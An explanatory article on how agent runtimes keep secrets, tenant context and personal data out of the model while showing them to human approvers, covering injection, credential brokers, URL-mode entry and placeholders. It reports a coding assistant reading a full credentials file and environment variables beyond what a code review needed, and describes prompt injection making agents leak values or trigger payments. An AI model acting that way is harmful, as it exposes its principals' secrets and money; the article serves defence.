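# Showing sensitive values to human reviewers of AI agents while keeping them from the model and the transcript

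## Who sees an agent's action, and where the conflict lies

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act through tools, for instance by querying a database or paying an invoice. Some of these actions cost money or are hard to reverse, so many firms have a human reviewer approve them first. To decide, the reviewer often needs details that the firm would rather keep from the model and out of its logs, such as which client's account the money will leave. Developers therefore have to decide who may see each value.

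### How an agent acts

The language model only produces text. The ordinary code around it, called the runtime, builds the model's input, runs its tools and records what happens. At each step the runtime assembles the model context, which is all the text the model receives: standing instructions, tool descriptions, the user's request and whatever has happened so far. It sends this text to the model, usually over the network to a company that runs the model on its own servers. The reply may contain a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with given arguments.

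The runtime checks that the call is well formed and often adds arguments that the model did not write. If the firm's rules require approval, the runtime pauses and shows an approval card, where the reviewer sees the pending action and decides whether to allow it. After approval, the runtime runs the tool and adds the result to the model context, and the model writes its next message or call. Throughout, the runtime saves messages, calls, results and approvals in a record called the transcript.

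A model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the runtime normally sends the whole history again each time. In a task of twenty steps, a tool result that arrives at step three is sent again in all seventeen later requests, unless the runtime trims it. Some providers offer to keep the conversation on their own servers instead, which avoids the resending but means that the provider stores any sensitive values in it. Security Arsenal, a security vendor, describes on its blog a decoy model server that received a request from a real coding agent's session. The request contained the conversation history, a listing of the developer's files and the full list of functions the agent could run. This is only one case, but the contents are what one would expect from the way the loop works.

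### Four readers of one refund

Suppose a firm does the billing for many client companies on one shared system, and its agent proposes refunds. The model writes a tool call for a refund of EUR 1,840.00 on invoice INV-208. The runtime adds the tenant, tn_4471, which identifies the client company to the shared system. This kind of data is called tenant context. The runtime also adds an API key, a secret string that the payment processor accepts as proof that the request comes from the firm. Staff know this key by its label, refunds-prod. Two more values do not exist yet. The processor will issue a refund number when it carries out the refund, and because this client's account is in dollars, it will also calculate the dollar amount to charge.

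Four parties may read any of these values, counting machines that receive them as well as people who look at them.

The model sees an agent's action, and whoever operates the model can see it too, because an ordinary provider's servers hold the text in readable form to compute on it. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a partial exception, in which the prompt travels encrypted to protected hardware and only the code running inside can read it. The hardware signs a certificate identifying that code, which the customer can check before sending anything. So far this is a small part of the market. Miller puts such providers' share of traffic at 0.5% or less on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many model hosts.

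The tool, here the payment processor, also receives the action, and it cannot act on a missing key or a blanked-out account. The reviewer sees the action too, as does anyone who opens the transcript afterwards, such as engineers looking for a bug, auditors, and perhaps an outside company that hosts the logs. The table lists what each of them needs.

| Value | Comes from | Model and its provider | Tool (payment processor) | Reviewer | Reader of the transcript |
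|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice INV-208 | Model's tool call | Needs it | Needs it | Needs it | Needs it |
| EUR 1,840.00 | Model's tool call | Needs it | Needs it | Needs it | Needs it |
| Tenant tn_4471 | Runtime | No need | Needs it, to find the right account | Needs it, with the client's name | Auditors need it; an engineer fixing a bug usually does not |
| Label of the key, refunds-prod | Runtime | No need | No need | Useful, as a sign that real money will move | Useful |
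| The key itself | Runtime | Should never have it | Needs it | No need | Should never have it |
| Refund number | Processor, afterwards | Only if a later step uses it | Creates it | Cannot see it before approving | Needs it |
| Dollar amount charged | Processor, afterwards | Only if a later step uses it | Creates it | Cannot see it before approving | Needs it |

The invoice number and the amount do not identify the tenant, the client whose money will move, because each client numbers its own invoices and several may well have an INV-208. Suppose a runtime fault carries over the tenant from the previous task. The reviewer gets a card with the two arguments that the model wrote, compares them with the customer's complaint, finds both correct and approves. EUR 1,840.00 then leaves the wrong client's account, and the reviewer could not have caught the error from the card.

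Giving the model the tenant ID lets it write tn_4471 into the call, so the card shows it with the rest, but this also puts the value in the model's context. The runtime then resends it at every later step, and the provider or a company in between may store it. The model may copy it into an email or a search query. An attacker can also try to make the model pass it on by planting instructions in a document the agent reads (prompt injection). The transcript keeps the value too, where everyone with access to the log can see it.

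The conflict arises mainly because a simple runtime uses the model's tool call as the instruction to the tool, the content of the card and the entry in the log. An engineer who adds or removes a value for one reader therefore does so for all of them, so removing a value to protect the log also hides it from the reviewer. Agents don't have to work this way, because just before execution the runtime has the complete action, including the parts the model never wrote, and could give each reader a different view. With separate views, however, the card may differ from the action that runs, and a reviewer who approves a faulty card is no better off than the one who refunded from the wrong account.

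The reviewer's side of the system isn't a safe place for everything either. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) reports that coding agents have put more than 13,000 screenshots into public repositories. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* describes approval settings that saved passwords along with the commands developers had approved.

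### What exposure does, by kind of value

"Sensitive" covers values that do quite different harm when the wrong person reads them, and the right treatment differs accordingly.

A credential is a value that lets its holder act, such as a password, an access token or the key behind the label refunds-prod. A thief can use a stolen credential very quickly. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes six rented cloud machines that stole 53 decoy keys for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, over six days. Within ten seconds of each theft, they tried to use the key to run the cheapest AI model Amazon hosts. Those keys came from web servers, not prompts, but a thief who finds a key in a prompt can use it just as quickly. However, credentials are replaceable, and if somebody notices the leak and the firm cancels the credential, every stray copy becomes useless. Credentials are also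 the easy case for approval, because seeing the characters of a key doesn't help a reviewer make a better decision.

Internal identifiers and tenant context are harder cases. In a well-built system, tn_4471 does not give access to anything by itself, because the system checks the caller's rights before it returns any records. Exposure does slower damage. An outsider can link records across logs, learn that two actions concern the same client, or try the identifier on a part of the system that fails to check rights. The firm also cannot easily change the identifier, since its other records depend on it. Yet reviewers need this value more than any other, and hiding tenant context from them may well do more harm than a leak would.

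Exposing personal data harms someone outside the transaction, who has no say in how the agent works. The refund call contains no personal data, but a tool that looked up INV-208 would probably return the customer's name and address, and the runtime would add the whole result to the model context. Such data is hard to retract. Truffle Security, which makes a scanner for leaked secrets, traced a live AWS key linked to a Brazilian lending company to a chatbot conversation into which someone had pasted their code. The conversation was in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and about 18 copies of the data existed. The owner of a key can cancel it, but a customer whose home address leaked this way would have no comparable remedy.

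The differences also limit what automatic filters can do. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* advises firms to strip known key formats from requests, but warns that this misses sensitive data that does not look like a key. Such a filter would miss both tn_4471 and a street address.

### Evidence that values in prompts reach other people

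Customers normally cannot see what happens to a prompt after they send it. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, HD Moore (2026), chief research officer at the security company Dragos, reports testing this by putting traceable secrets into two million AI prompts. He says he found three breached providers, theft of prompts, and disregard for Zero Data Retention settings. Under Zero Data Retention, a provider promises not to routinely store prompts and responses after processing a request, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), a news report by the anoni.net community.

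Each prompt contained a web address that existed nowhere else, along with fake AWS keys for an empty account. Moore sent each secret in only one request to one provider, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which relays an account in Ars Technica. No legitimate system had any reason to open the address or try the keys. Any person or machine that did so had seen the prompt, and Moore could tell which prompt and where he had sent it.

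The test ran from July to November 2026. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that, in the worst case, thieves took a couple of hundred AWS keys. They tried some within hours and later made tens of thousands of requests with them. UA.News reports that they looked for stored files and more passwords, tried to switch on AI models at the account holder's expense, and created their own user accounts to keep access. The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, so Moore infers that the copying took place at the entrance to the provider's infrastructure. If he is right, instructing the model to keep a value secret could not have helped, because no model handled those requests.

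Some of the exposure required no break-in, because resellers on a marketplace for AI services could view and keep customers' prompts with standard logging functions. Moore established this by sending identical requests for the same model through different resellers and noting which routes led to someone using the secrets. He also recorded visits to his secret addresses from a Chinese AI laboratory's systems after more than half of the requests to its models between July and October, and after about two-thirds of those marked as Zero Data Retention or "no data collection". An immediate visit would not prove storage, since a system might open links automatically while it processes a prompt, but a visit days later shows that someone kept the address. *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* mentions one address that someone in China opened twenty-four days after Moore had sent it, and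 others that were visited days later despite the zero-retention setting. Cybernews quotes Moore as saying that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop".

OpenRouter responded by removing three providers and withdrawing the Zero Data Retention label from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is a provider's entry point for one model). It said its own systems had not been breached. By 1 December it had not named the three providers, and the accounts that do name them disagree. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* summarises the explanations that three hosts have given for how prompts got out. At Together AI, a coding agent exposed a repository credential on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts from June and July. At Phala, an attacker broke into a server that was processing requests in October. At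 Novita, a routing error sent some requests to the model developer's own service for more than five months. A customer could have prevented any of this only by choosing another host or leaving the value out of the prompt. Phala runs only the protected hardware that Miller describes, so that hardware does not guarantee privacy by itself.

Dragos sells threat detection and other security products, so it benefits from alarming results, but its central finding has other support. OpenRouter acted on the report, and other researchers had already seen something similar in April 2026, when they passed decoy AWS keys through free routers (services that forward requests to models). According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, seventeen of the routers touched the keys, and one emptied a cryptocurrency wallet whose key the researchers had deliberately exposed.

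Moore found the trouble largely among hosting companies and resellers, so his result does not show that every provider discloses conversations. He recommends running models on one's own machines or, failing that, dealing directly with a major provider. A billing firm that followed this advice would face less of this risk, although AI providers commonly store prompts for purposes such as abuse monitoring, some for days and some indefinitely. Moore's count of three breached providers is a minimum, however, because a thief who copies a key and never tries it leaves no trace. He also sent each secret only once, whereas an agent with the refund key in its model context would send it at every step, possibly through a different host each time.

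A value can leave the firm this way without an attacker inside it. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case that NordLayer found with its product AI Scout. A quality assurance engineer had asked an AI coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to a configuration file for an access token to GitLab, where the company kept its code. The same file held production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the entire file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time the contents went to an outside AI service. Later, in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it retrieved all the computer's environment variables, the named settings that programs read when they start, and these contained more passwords. Its output acknowledged the leak and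 recommended replacing the credentials only after that.

NordLayer, like Dragos, sells security products, and its own product found this incident. A single incident doesn't show how common such sessions are, and TechRadar reports no misuse of the passwords. The case is useful because the work was ordinary. The engineer wanted a code review, and the instructions named a real file containing a real token. Vakaris Noreika, a cybersecurity expert at NordLayer, says engineers frequently tell assistants to fetch credentials directly, and that assistants can repeat the behaviour in later tasks without anyone noticing. The review needed only one secret from the file, the GitLab token, and only the code that contacted GitLab had to hold it.

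## Supplying sensitive values without passing them through the model

For each value a tool needs, a developer must decide whether to give the model the value itself, a reference to it, or nothing. The model needs the value itself when it has to reason about it. For example, before proposing a refund, it compares the invoice with the customer's claim, so it must be able to read an amount such as EUR 1,840.00. A reference is enough when the model only has to pick a value or carry it from one step to the next, as when it sends a letter to an address it has no reason to read. The model needs nothing when the runtime would fill in the same value whatever the model wrote.

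The model never needs the API key, because the runtime can select the right key for the payment processor. It usually doesn't need the tenant either, since each complaint concerns one client and the runtime can look up which. But if somebody asks the agent to compare the unpaid invoices of two clients, the model has to indicate which client each query is about, so it needs at least a reference to each one.

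### Two schemas for one tool

When the model needs nothing, the runtime can add the value to the tool call after the model has written it. This is runtime injection. It requires two schemas for the same tool, a schema being a machine-readable list of a function's arguments and their types. The model receives the shorter one:

```json
{
  "name": "refund_invoice",
  "description": "Refund an invoice. The system selects the client.",
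  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "invoice": { "type": "string" },
      "amount":  { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["invoice", "amount"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The runtime checks the finished call against the full one:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "invoice":    { "type": "string" },
    "amount":     { "type": "string" },
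    "tenant":     { "type": "string" },
    "credential": { "enum": ["refunds-prod", "refunds-test"] }
  },
  "required": ["invoice", "amount", "tenant", "credential"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The `credential` field holds the label of a key, and the key itself appears in neither schema. The last setting, `additionalProperties: false`, makes a call invalid if it contains any field that the schema does not list. A refund then goes through these steps:

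1. A member of staff signs in and opens the customer's complaint. The runtime looks up which client the complaint belongs to, checks that this person may act for that client, and sets the tenant for the task to tn_4471.
2. The runtime sends the model the complaint and the shorter schema.
3. The model writes a call with INV-208 and EUR 1,840.00.
4. The runtime checks the call against the shorter schema and refuses it if the model has added a tenant or a credential.
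5. The runtime adds tn_4471 and refunds-prod, and checks the result against the full schema.
6. The reviewer sees the complete action. After approval, the runtime fetches the key and sends the refund to the processor.

In the first step, the runtime has to get the tenant from the signed-in session and the firm's records. If it took the tenant from the conversation, or from a field the user's browser fills in, anyone who could edit that text could choose the client.

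The check in the fourth step is easy to leave out because the model has no tenant field to fill in. But the model can still add one, either by inventing it or by following an instruction that an attacker has planted in the complaint. If the runtime merges the model's arguments with its own without checking them, the model's tenant may overwrite the right one, depending on the order of the merge. Some validators silently drop unknown fields, which prevents the wrong refund but also discards a sign of a possible attack. It is better to refuse the call and log the attempt. The error message returned to the model should name the forbidden field without giving the correct value.

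Deleting a sensitive value after the model writes it is less safe than never passing it through the model, because copies can remain. In AI SDK, Vercel's toolkit for building agents, developers can use a schema to remove fields from the tool input the model writes. AI SDK's *Tool Approvals* warns that the approval messages still keep the original input, including the removed fields.

### How three frameworks do it

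Agent frameworks are libraries that supply much of the runtime. The AI SDK comes closest to the pair of schemas above. Its *Runtime and Tool Context* explains that each tool has an `inputSchema` for what the model writes and can have a `contextSchema` for what the application supplies. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, the developer creates one object for the whole run, and the tools read what they need from it. OpenAI's *Context management* states that the SDK does not send this object to the model. LangChain, an open-source framework, uses a function parameter called `runtime`. According to LangChain's *Tools*, the framework omits this parameter from the schema it sends to the model and fills it in when the tool runs.

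| | AI SDK | OpenAI Agents SDK | LangChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the application puts the value | In a separate context for each tool | In one object for the whole run | In a context object for the run |
| Which tools can read it | Only the tool that it belongs to | Every tool in the run | Any tool with the `runtime` parameter |
| What happens to it while a reviewer decides | The application supplies it again when the run resumes | The SDK saves it if the application saves the paused run | The application supplies it again when the run resumes |

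Which tools can read a value matters most to firms that use tools written by others. Vercel says that in its design, an untrusted tool cannot read another tool's credentials. If all tools share a single object, a third-party currency converter could read a payment key that only the refund tool needs. In OpenAI's design, tools can also modify the shared object, so a faulty tool could change the tenant for every later step, whereas LangChain treats the run's context as fixed.

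Human review makes storage a problem because the reviewer may take hours, and the runtime has to keep the unfinished action somewhere. OpenAI's *Results and state* explains that an approval interrupts the run, which then returns its state instead of a final answer. An application that waits overnight will normally save that state. OpenAI's *Context Management*, the guide to the JavaScript version, advises developers who save the state to keep secrets out of the context object. Otherwise, adding an approval step could cause a firm to write its payment key to disk. LangChain's saved checkpoints include the conversation state and configuration but not the run's context, according to an answer on its forum, *How to send sensitive data like auth tokens across nodes*.

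Leaving the context out of the saved run creates a different risk, because the application has to supply the tenant again after the approval and could mistakenly supply a different one from the one the reviewer saw. The AI SDK can sign an approval so that later changes invalidate it, but it lists only the tool's name, the call's ID and the input arguments as covered by the signature, not the injected tenant. A developer can address both risks by saving tn_4471 and the label refunds-prod with the pending action, comparing them with the fresh values before execution, and fetching the key only then.

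None of these frameworks can stop a developer from accidentally revealing the value to the model. In OpenAI's example, the tool reads a name from the hidden object and returns "User John is 47 years old", showing the model a name that the SDK had kept from it. That is harmless, but a refund tool that returned "Refunded INV-208 for tn_4471" would expose the injected value in the same way, so the runtime also has to remove sensitive values from tool results.

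The value can also reach the model before the call if a developer puts it, for example a client's name, in a tool description or the agent's instructions, since both are part of the prompt. The AI SDK lets developers vary tool descriptions by tenant and sends the descriptions to the model at each step. OpenAI similarly lets a function write the agent's instructions from the context object.

A developer can also forget to use injection. One page of LangChain's documentation shows a tool that takes the user's ID from the run's context and another that lets the model supply it. If somebody copied the second tool into a shared system without further checks, one user could ask the agent for another user's record. LangChain's older guide, *How to pass run time values to a tool*, warns about this risk and says that the application should set the user ID.

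Logs need separate attention. The AI SDK sends monitoring services only the context values that the developer lists, but the full values still reach other parts of the application, including the results the SDK returns. The SDK's documentation describes this filter as a way to reduce exposure, not as a general security boundary.

### Credential brokers

Runtime injection keeps the key from the model, but the tool's code may still receive it. That is probably acceptable for a short refund function that the firm wrote itself. It is much riskier if the agent writes and runs its own code, because an instruction planted by an attacker could lead the agent to write code that prints the key.

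A credential broker keeps the key out of the agent's code as well. It is a separate program that holds the keys and sits between the agent's code and outside services. The agent's code sends a request without a key. The broker checks the destination, adds the key if the destination matches the one on file for that key, and forwards the request. The agent's code then receives the reply.

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), who work for Corvic AI, describe and test the company's broker, Corvic Security Vault, in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. The vault keeps a record, called a connector, for each outside service. The connector contains the service's address, the connection type, the secret and the HTTP header (a labelled line sent with a web request) that carries the secret. It also records whether the connection is active or has expired. The agent's code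 receives only a list of connector names.

In this design the model chooses the connector, which works for the billing firm as long as all its clients share one payment key. If each client had its own key, choosing a connector would mean choosing a client, so the runtime should choose both the connector and the tenant.

The researchers ran two experiments on 27 September 2026, both inside the isolated environment where the product runs agents' code. In one, the code had a connector for GitHub. The code requested its account details from GitHub without supplying a credential, and GitHub returned an account, so the vault must have added the key. The code found no key in the headers of the request it had prepared or in its environment variables. It also sent requests to echo services, which return whatever they receive, and no key came back. A request to OpenAI's interface failed for lack of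 a key, as it should have, so the vault had not sent GitHub's key there.

The other experiment used a connector for FRED, the economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The code also searched twelve file locations where credentials are often stored, and tried the internal addresses where programs on Amazon's and Google's clouds can get credentials. It found no keys in the files, and the cloud addresses did not respond.

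Across both experiments, Kenney and colleagues report 16 checks in seven groups, and all 16 had the secure outcome they had specified beforehand. Five tested whether the vault attached the key for the right host, and one tested whether an authorised call worked. The other ten were split evenly among environment variables, files, unrelated websites, the key's visibility to the calling code, and cloud credentials.

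However, the FRED connector did not work. FRED expects the key in the web address, but the connector was set up to send it in a header, so FRED returned an error saying the key was missing. The researchers warn that keeping keys in one place does not ensure correct configuration. They scored function separately from security, so the failure does not lower the count of 16. It does weaken the finding that the echo services received no key, because nothing in the FRED experiment showed that the vault was attaching a key to any request. The GitHub experiment is more convincing because the connection demonstrably worked.

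The company ran all sixteen checks on its own product, in its own account. They can show that the design works in ordinary use, but they are much weaker evidence that it would withstand a determined attacker. The researchers did not test what happens when a service redirects a request to another address, or when an attacker controls an approved service. They looked for keys mainly by matching common formats, which could miss a key in an unusual format. They also did not verify how the vault encrypts keys or separates its customers' data, which a firm that handles money for many clients would want to know.

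### Entering a secret where the model cannot read it

Injection and brokers work once the firm has the secret. Sometimes a person has to supply it during a task, for example when a new client wants refunds from a payment account that the firm has never used. If the agent asks for the secret in the chat, the person's reply puts it in the model's context and the transcript. With out-of-band entry, the person types the secret into a web page that sends it directly to the server that will use it. The agent learns only that the person agreed to open the page.

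The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, restricts how servers can ask users for sensitive values. A server offers tools, and a client is the program that connects the agent to them. Servers can request information in form mode or URL mode. In form mode, the client displays a form and passes the user's answers to the server, so the client can read them. In URL mode, the user opens a web page and the client sees only its address. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), in the version of the standard dated 28 July 2026, prohibits form mode for passwords, API keys, access tokens and payment credentials, and requires servers to use URL mode instead.

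The rule covers only secrets that grant access or authorise transactions. It leaves names, email addresses and similar details to the server's discretion. The tenant ID and a customer's street address could therefore go through a form. Vercel's *Form mode vs URL mode in MCP elicitation* describes form answers as passing through the model's context. A firm that wants to keep such values from the model needs a stricter rule of its own.

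If the refund server needs the new client's key, it answers the tool call with a web address and a short explanation. The client must show the user the full address and may not open or preload the page until the user agrees. It must then open the page so that neither the client nor the model can read it. On iOS, for example, the specification recommends one built-in browser window, SFSafariViewController, and rejects another, WKWebView. The user types in the key, and the server stores it under that user's identity. The client then repeats the original tool call. The server may use the key from then on but must never send it to the client.

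The client reports `accept` as soon as the user agrees to open the page. The user may not have finished the page, or even typed anything, so an `accept` in a transcript does not show that the user approved a payment. The server has to check separately whether the user completed the page.

The server must also check that the person who opens the page is the one it made the link for. Otherwise, an attacker could start the process and send the link to another user of the same server. If that user connected their payment account, the server would attach it to the attacker's session. The Model Context Protocol suggests comparing the login in the browser with the login that started the request.

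A firm can only use URL mode if its client supports it. Vercel compared ten clients in August 2026 and found that VS Code, OpenAI Codex and Cloudflare's Agents SDK supported both URL and form modes. Claude Code's documentation covered both, but there was an unresolved report of URL mode failing. Vercel's own AI SDK supported only forms, and Gemini CLI and Claude.ai supported neither. Support may well spread, because a second standard, Agent Client Protocol (2026), adopted the same two modes in July. If a client lacks URL mode, the rule still forbids the server from asking for the key in a form, so the firm has to collect the key before the agent starts, for instance on an administration page.

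### What code and the reviewer have to check instead

A model that never sees the tenant cannot detect when the tenant is wrong. In the earlier case of the carried-over tenant, a model that had seen the client's name might have detected that the complaint mentioned a different company. No firm should rely on this, but injection removes the possibility, so another check has to catch the error.

Different clients can have the same invoice number, so the runtime should check that the customer and amount on INV-208 match those in the complaint, as well as that the invoice exists in the tenant's records. Starting each task with an empty context also helps, because nothing from an earlier tenant can carry over. In the AI SDK, approval rules can read the injected values, so code can stop a bad call before it reaches a reviewer. One AI SDK example denies payments for anyone who is not an administrator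 and sends an administrator's payments above 1,000 to a person for approval.

However, code can repeat a mistake that is already in the record. If someone filed the complaint under the wrong client, the complaint's record and the tool call will match, but both will be wrong. The reviewer may still recognise the error if the approval card names the client.

Injection also makes some failures harder for the model to handle. If the processor rejects a refund because the client's account is closed, the model can't identify the account from the error. It may retry the refund or ask the customer for an account number that the customer doesn't have. The runtime can prevent much of this by returning a plain message, such as "The client's account cannot make refunds. Staff should take over."

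Hiding a key also does not limit what the agent can do with it. An attacker doesn't have to steal the key behind refunds-prod if a planted instruction can make the agent request the refund. The model writes a valid call for another invoice, the broker adds the key, and the processor pays. Kenney and colleagues scored several threats by multiplying likelihood and impact, with a maximum of 25. In their assessment, the vault reduces the risk from secrets pasted into prompts from 25 to 4, but the risk from planted instructions only from 25 to 12 and the risk from connectors with too much authority only from 20 to 15. These scores are their own judgements, and the researchers suggest running an established set of prompt-injection tests against the vault to measure the remaining risk. The vault probably can't do much about excessive authority, since a key that can move money can do so wherever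 the firm stores it.

The firm therefore has to restrict the key and the calls separately. It can ask the processor for a key that permits refunds but not other payments, and use a different key for reading invoices. Its code can check the destination, tenant and number of requests before the broker adds the key. Kenney and colleagues recommend human approval for transfers, deletions and bulk exports, among other actions. A daily refund limit for each client would cap the loss if a reviewer approved a bad call.

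## Replacing sensitive values with placeholders the model can use

The model doesn't need to know some of the values it handles, so a reference to them is enough. For example, after the refund on INV-208, the agent should email the customer a confirmation. The model has to put the customer's email address in the right argument of the email tool, but none of its decisions depend on the address itself. The runtime can therefore give the model a placeholder such as `[EMAIL_1]` and replace it with the real address just before the email goes out, a step called rebinding.

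### A planning model that sees only names

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Simon Willison, 2023) proposed an early design of this kind, intended to protect email assistants from prompt injection rather than to keep data private. The design divides the work between a privileged model, which takes the user's request and can run tools, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary code, which Willison calls the controller, passes material between them, much as the runtime does here.

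Suppose the user wants a summary of their latest email. The privileged model calls the controller to fetch it. The controller stores the text as `$VAR1` and returns only that name. When the privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`, the controller sends the text to the quarantined model and stores the result as `$VAR2`. The privileged model then writes a reply containing `$VAR2`, and the controller fills in the summary when it displays the reply. The user can therefore read text that the privileged model never saw, and a reviewer who approves refunds needs to be able to do the same.

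The pattern does less to protect confidentiality, because the quarantined model still reads the whole email. A firm that wants to keep the text from outside providers would have to run that model on its own machines or do the work in ordinary code. Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It makes the assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and it fails if a single mistake passes untrusted text to the privileged model.

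Variable names also don't control where their contents go. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, builds on the pattern and adds this control. As Willison describes it, CaMeL turns the user's command into a short program and checks at each step that the data goes only to the right places. Placeholders such as `[EMAIL_1]` need a similar check, because a model that can't read an address can still send it to the wrong person.

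### The round trip of an email address

Suppose the tool that looks up INV-208 returns the customer's name, street address and email address, m.keller@example.com. The runtime has to find these values before it adds the result to the model context. This is easy if they come from labelled database fields, because the runtime can replace the whole field. Finding them in free text, such as the customer's complaint, is much harder.

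*Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) tested five open tools for detecting personal data on 1,000 synthetic documents in Russian and 1,000 in UK English. The best existing tool in each language left at least one whole value visible in 61% of the Russian documents and 58% of the English ones. Each document contained roughly 26 to 30 values, so a tool could find most of them and still fail on most documents. The leading English tool found 95.4% of the identifiers, such as bank and health service numbers, but sometimes missed a name in the signature after finding the full name elsewhere. Beskorovainyi's own engine hides every later mention of a value once it has found it. It left whole values visible in only 0.3% of the Russian documents and 0.2% of the English ones, but he had developed it on earlier documents from the same generator.

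Detectors also replace harmless text. In *Why LLMs Hate Fake Data*, the security company Attic Security reports that 65 of the 79 replacements in one session of its proxy were mistakes. Most of the wrongly replaced text was names of Microsoft permissions, which look like web domains because they contain dots. When the proxy replaced `Mail.ReadWrite` with a fake domain, the model couldn't tell which Microsoft function it was calling.

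Once the runtime has found the address, it stores it with the placeholder `[EMAIL_1]` in a session table and reuses that placeholder whenever the address comes up again. The table is as sensitive as the values in it. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes a proxy that encrypts the table with a separate key for each conversation. The proxy also keeps two histories, one with the real values for the user's screen and one with the replacements for the model. With a single history, the values restored for the screen would go back to the model on the next turn.

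A simple counter is enough to produce `[EMAIL_1]` and `[EMAIL_2]`. SlotGuard, a research system that Xia and Park (2026), in *SlotGuard*, built for coding agents, instead computes each identifier from the value:

$$u_s(v) = \mathrm{HMAC}_{k_s}(\tau(v) \parallel v)$$

Here $v$ is the value, $\tau(v)$ is its type (for example, "email"), and $\parallel$ joins the two. The key $k_s$ is secret and specific to session $s$. HMAC is a standard function that turns a key and a text into a fixed-length code, and $u_s(v)$ is the resulting identifier. An address keeps the same identifier throughout a session and gets a different one in the next. Without the key, nobody can test a guess such as m.keller@example.com by computing its identifier and comparing.

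When the model writes a call with `[EMAIL_1]` as the recipient, SlotGuard's runtime checks the placeholder before replacing it with the real value. The placeholder must exist in the session table, have the expected type, and stand for a value within the allowed scope. For a file, that scope is the part of the file system the task may use. An invented `[EMAIL_7]` fails because it isn't in the table, and `[PATH_1]` fails as a recipient because it isn't an email address.

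For an email address, the scope should also specify the tool and the argument. Otherwise, a planted instruction could make the model write `[EMAIL_1]` in the body of a message to an attacker, and the runtime would fill in the real address. Xia and Park acknowledge that SlotGuard can't stop this kind of theft. For credentials, the small open-source tool *sproxy (secure proxy)* checks the destination before rebinding, much as a credential broker does.

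Models don't always copy placeholders exactly. Beskorovainyi had two small local models write summaries and reply letters from his engine's output. In 760 English answers they altered 65 placeholders, and the engine, which tolerates changes such as a dropped bracket, restored them all. In Russian, where names change their endings, the engine correctly restored only 94.6% of name placeholders with the weaker model. Most of the errors were wrong forms of surnames produced by the engine. One model also wrote 106 placeholders that the engine had never issued.

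Tolerating damaged placeholders makes sense in text that a person will read. In a tool call, the runtime should reject a damaged placeholder and ask the model to rewrite the call, since a near match could select another customer's address. Beskorovainyi's test also didn't check whether each value returned to the right place in the text, which matters more for a payment than for a summary.

After the checks, the runtime inserts the address and sends the email. It then has to clean the reply, because tools often repeat their input. If the mail server returns the error "Mailbox m.keller@example.com is full", the runtime should replace the address with `[EMAIL_1]` before the model sees the message. Searching for the exact address isn't always enough, because the tool may return only "m.keller" or write the @ sign as `%40`. Attic Security's proxy therefore stores the username as well as the full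 address. For known errors, the runtime can avoid the problem by returning a fixed message such as "Not sent: mailbox full".

Ordinary tool output can also contain secrets that were never in the table. Xia and Park found one in the log of an agent session. A debugging command had listed the running programs, and one program's command line contained an Azure OpenAI key as a fallback setting. A scanner that looks only for `api_key=` followed by a value would have missed it. The runtime therefore has to scan every result for new secrets as well as for values it already knows. Labels that follow a value through copies can help catch secrets that these scans miss.

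### Four kinds of placeholder

Placeholders differ in how much of the original they keep. The table shows what each kind does to `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf`, an example file path from Xia and Park.

| Kind | What the model receives | What it can still do | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic label | `PATH` | Tell that there was a path | Tasks with two paths, and any tool call that needs the path |
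| Numbered label | `[PATH_1]` | Refer to this path and no other | Commands and queries that need a value in the usual form |
| Typed label that keeps structure | `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf` | Recognise a PDF in the legal folder and build a related path | Values with no parts that are safe to show |
| Fake value in the same format | `/Users/dana/orion/legal/budget_tom.pdf` | Treat it as an ordinary path | Tasks where the model draws conclusions from the fake details |

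An engineer at OVHcloud, a French cloud company, first tried a script that replaced every internal server address with `<PRIVATE_IP>`. The model then couldn't tell two servers apart, and the engineer had to put the real values back by hand. The billing agent would have the same trouble if it had to compare two clients' unpaid invoices and both clients appeared as `[CLIENT]`.

Numbering the placeholders solves this, and seems to be enough for some work. *MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used labels such as `<EMAIL_1>` in systems that remember facts about a user between conversations, and reported that the systems lost at most 1.6% of their usefulness.

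Numbered labels cause more trouble when the model has to write code. In Attic Security's first version, the model had to search login records for `[User_Email_1]`, but it invented a user named sarah.kowalski and searched for her instead. Labels also hide facts that the model needs. An analyst would be suspicious if someone logged in from the Netherlands and then from Russia, but two numbered labels don't show where the IP addresses are. A label also hides the misspelling in miicrosoft.com, a domain that an attacker might use to imitate Microsoft.

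Keeping part of a value's structure helps when its parts differ in sensitivity. In the file path, the model needs the folder and the file type but not the names of the owner, the firm or the document. An email address could keep its domain if the task required it. The tenant ID tn_4471 has no useful parts, so this method doesn't help with it.

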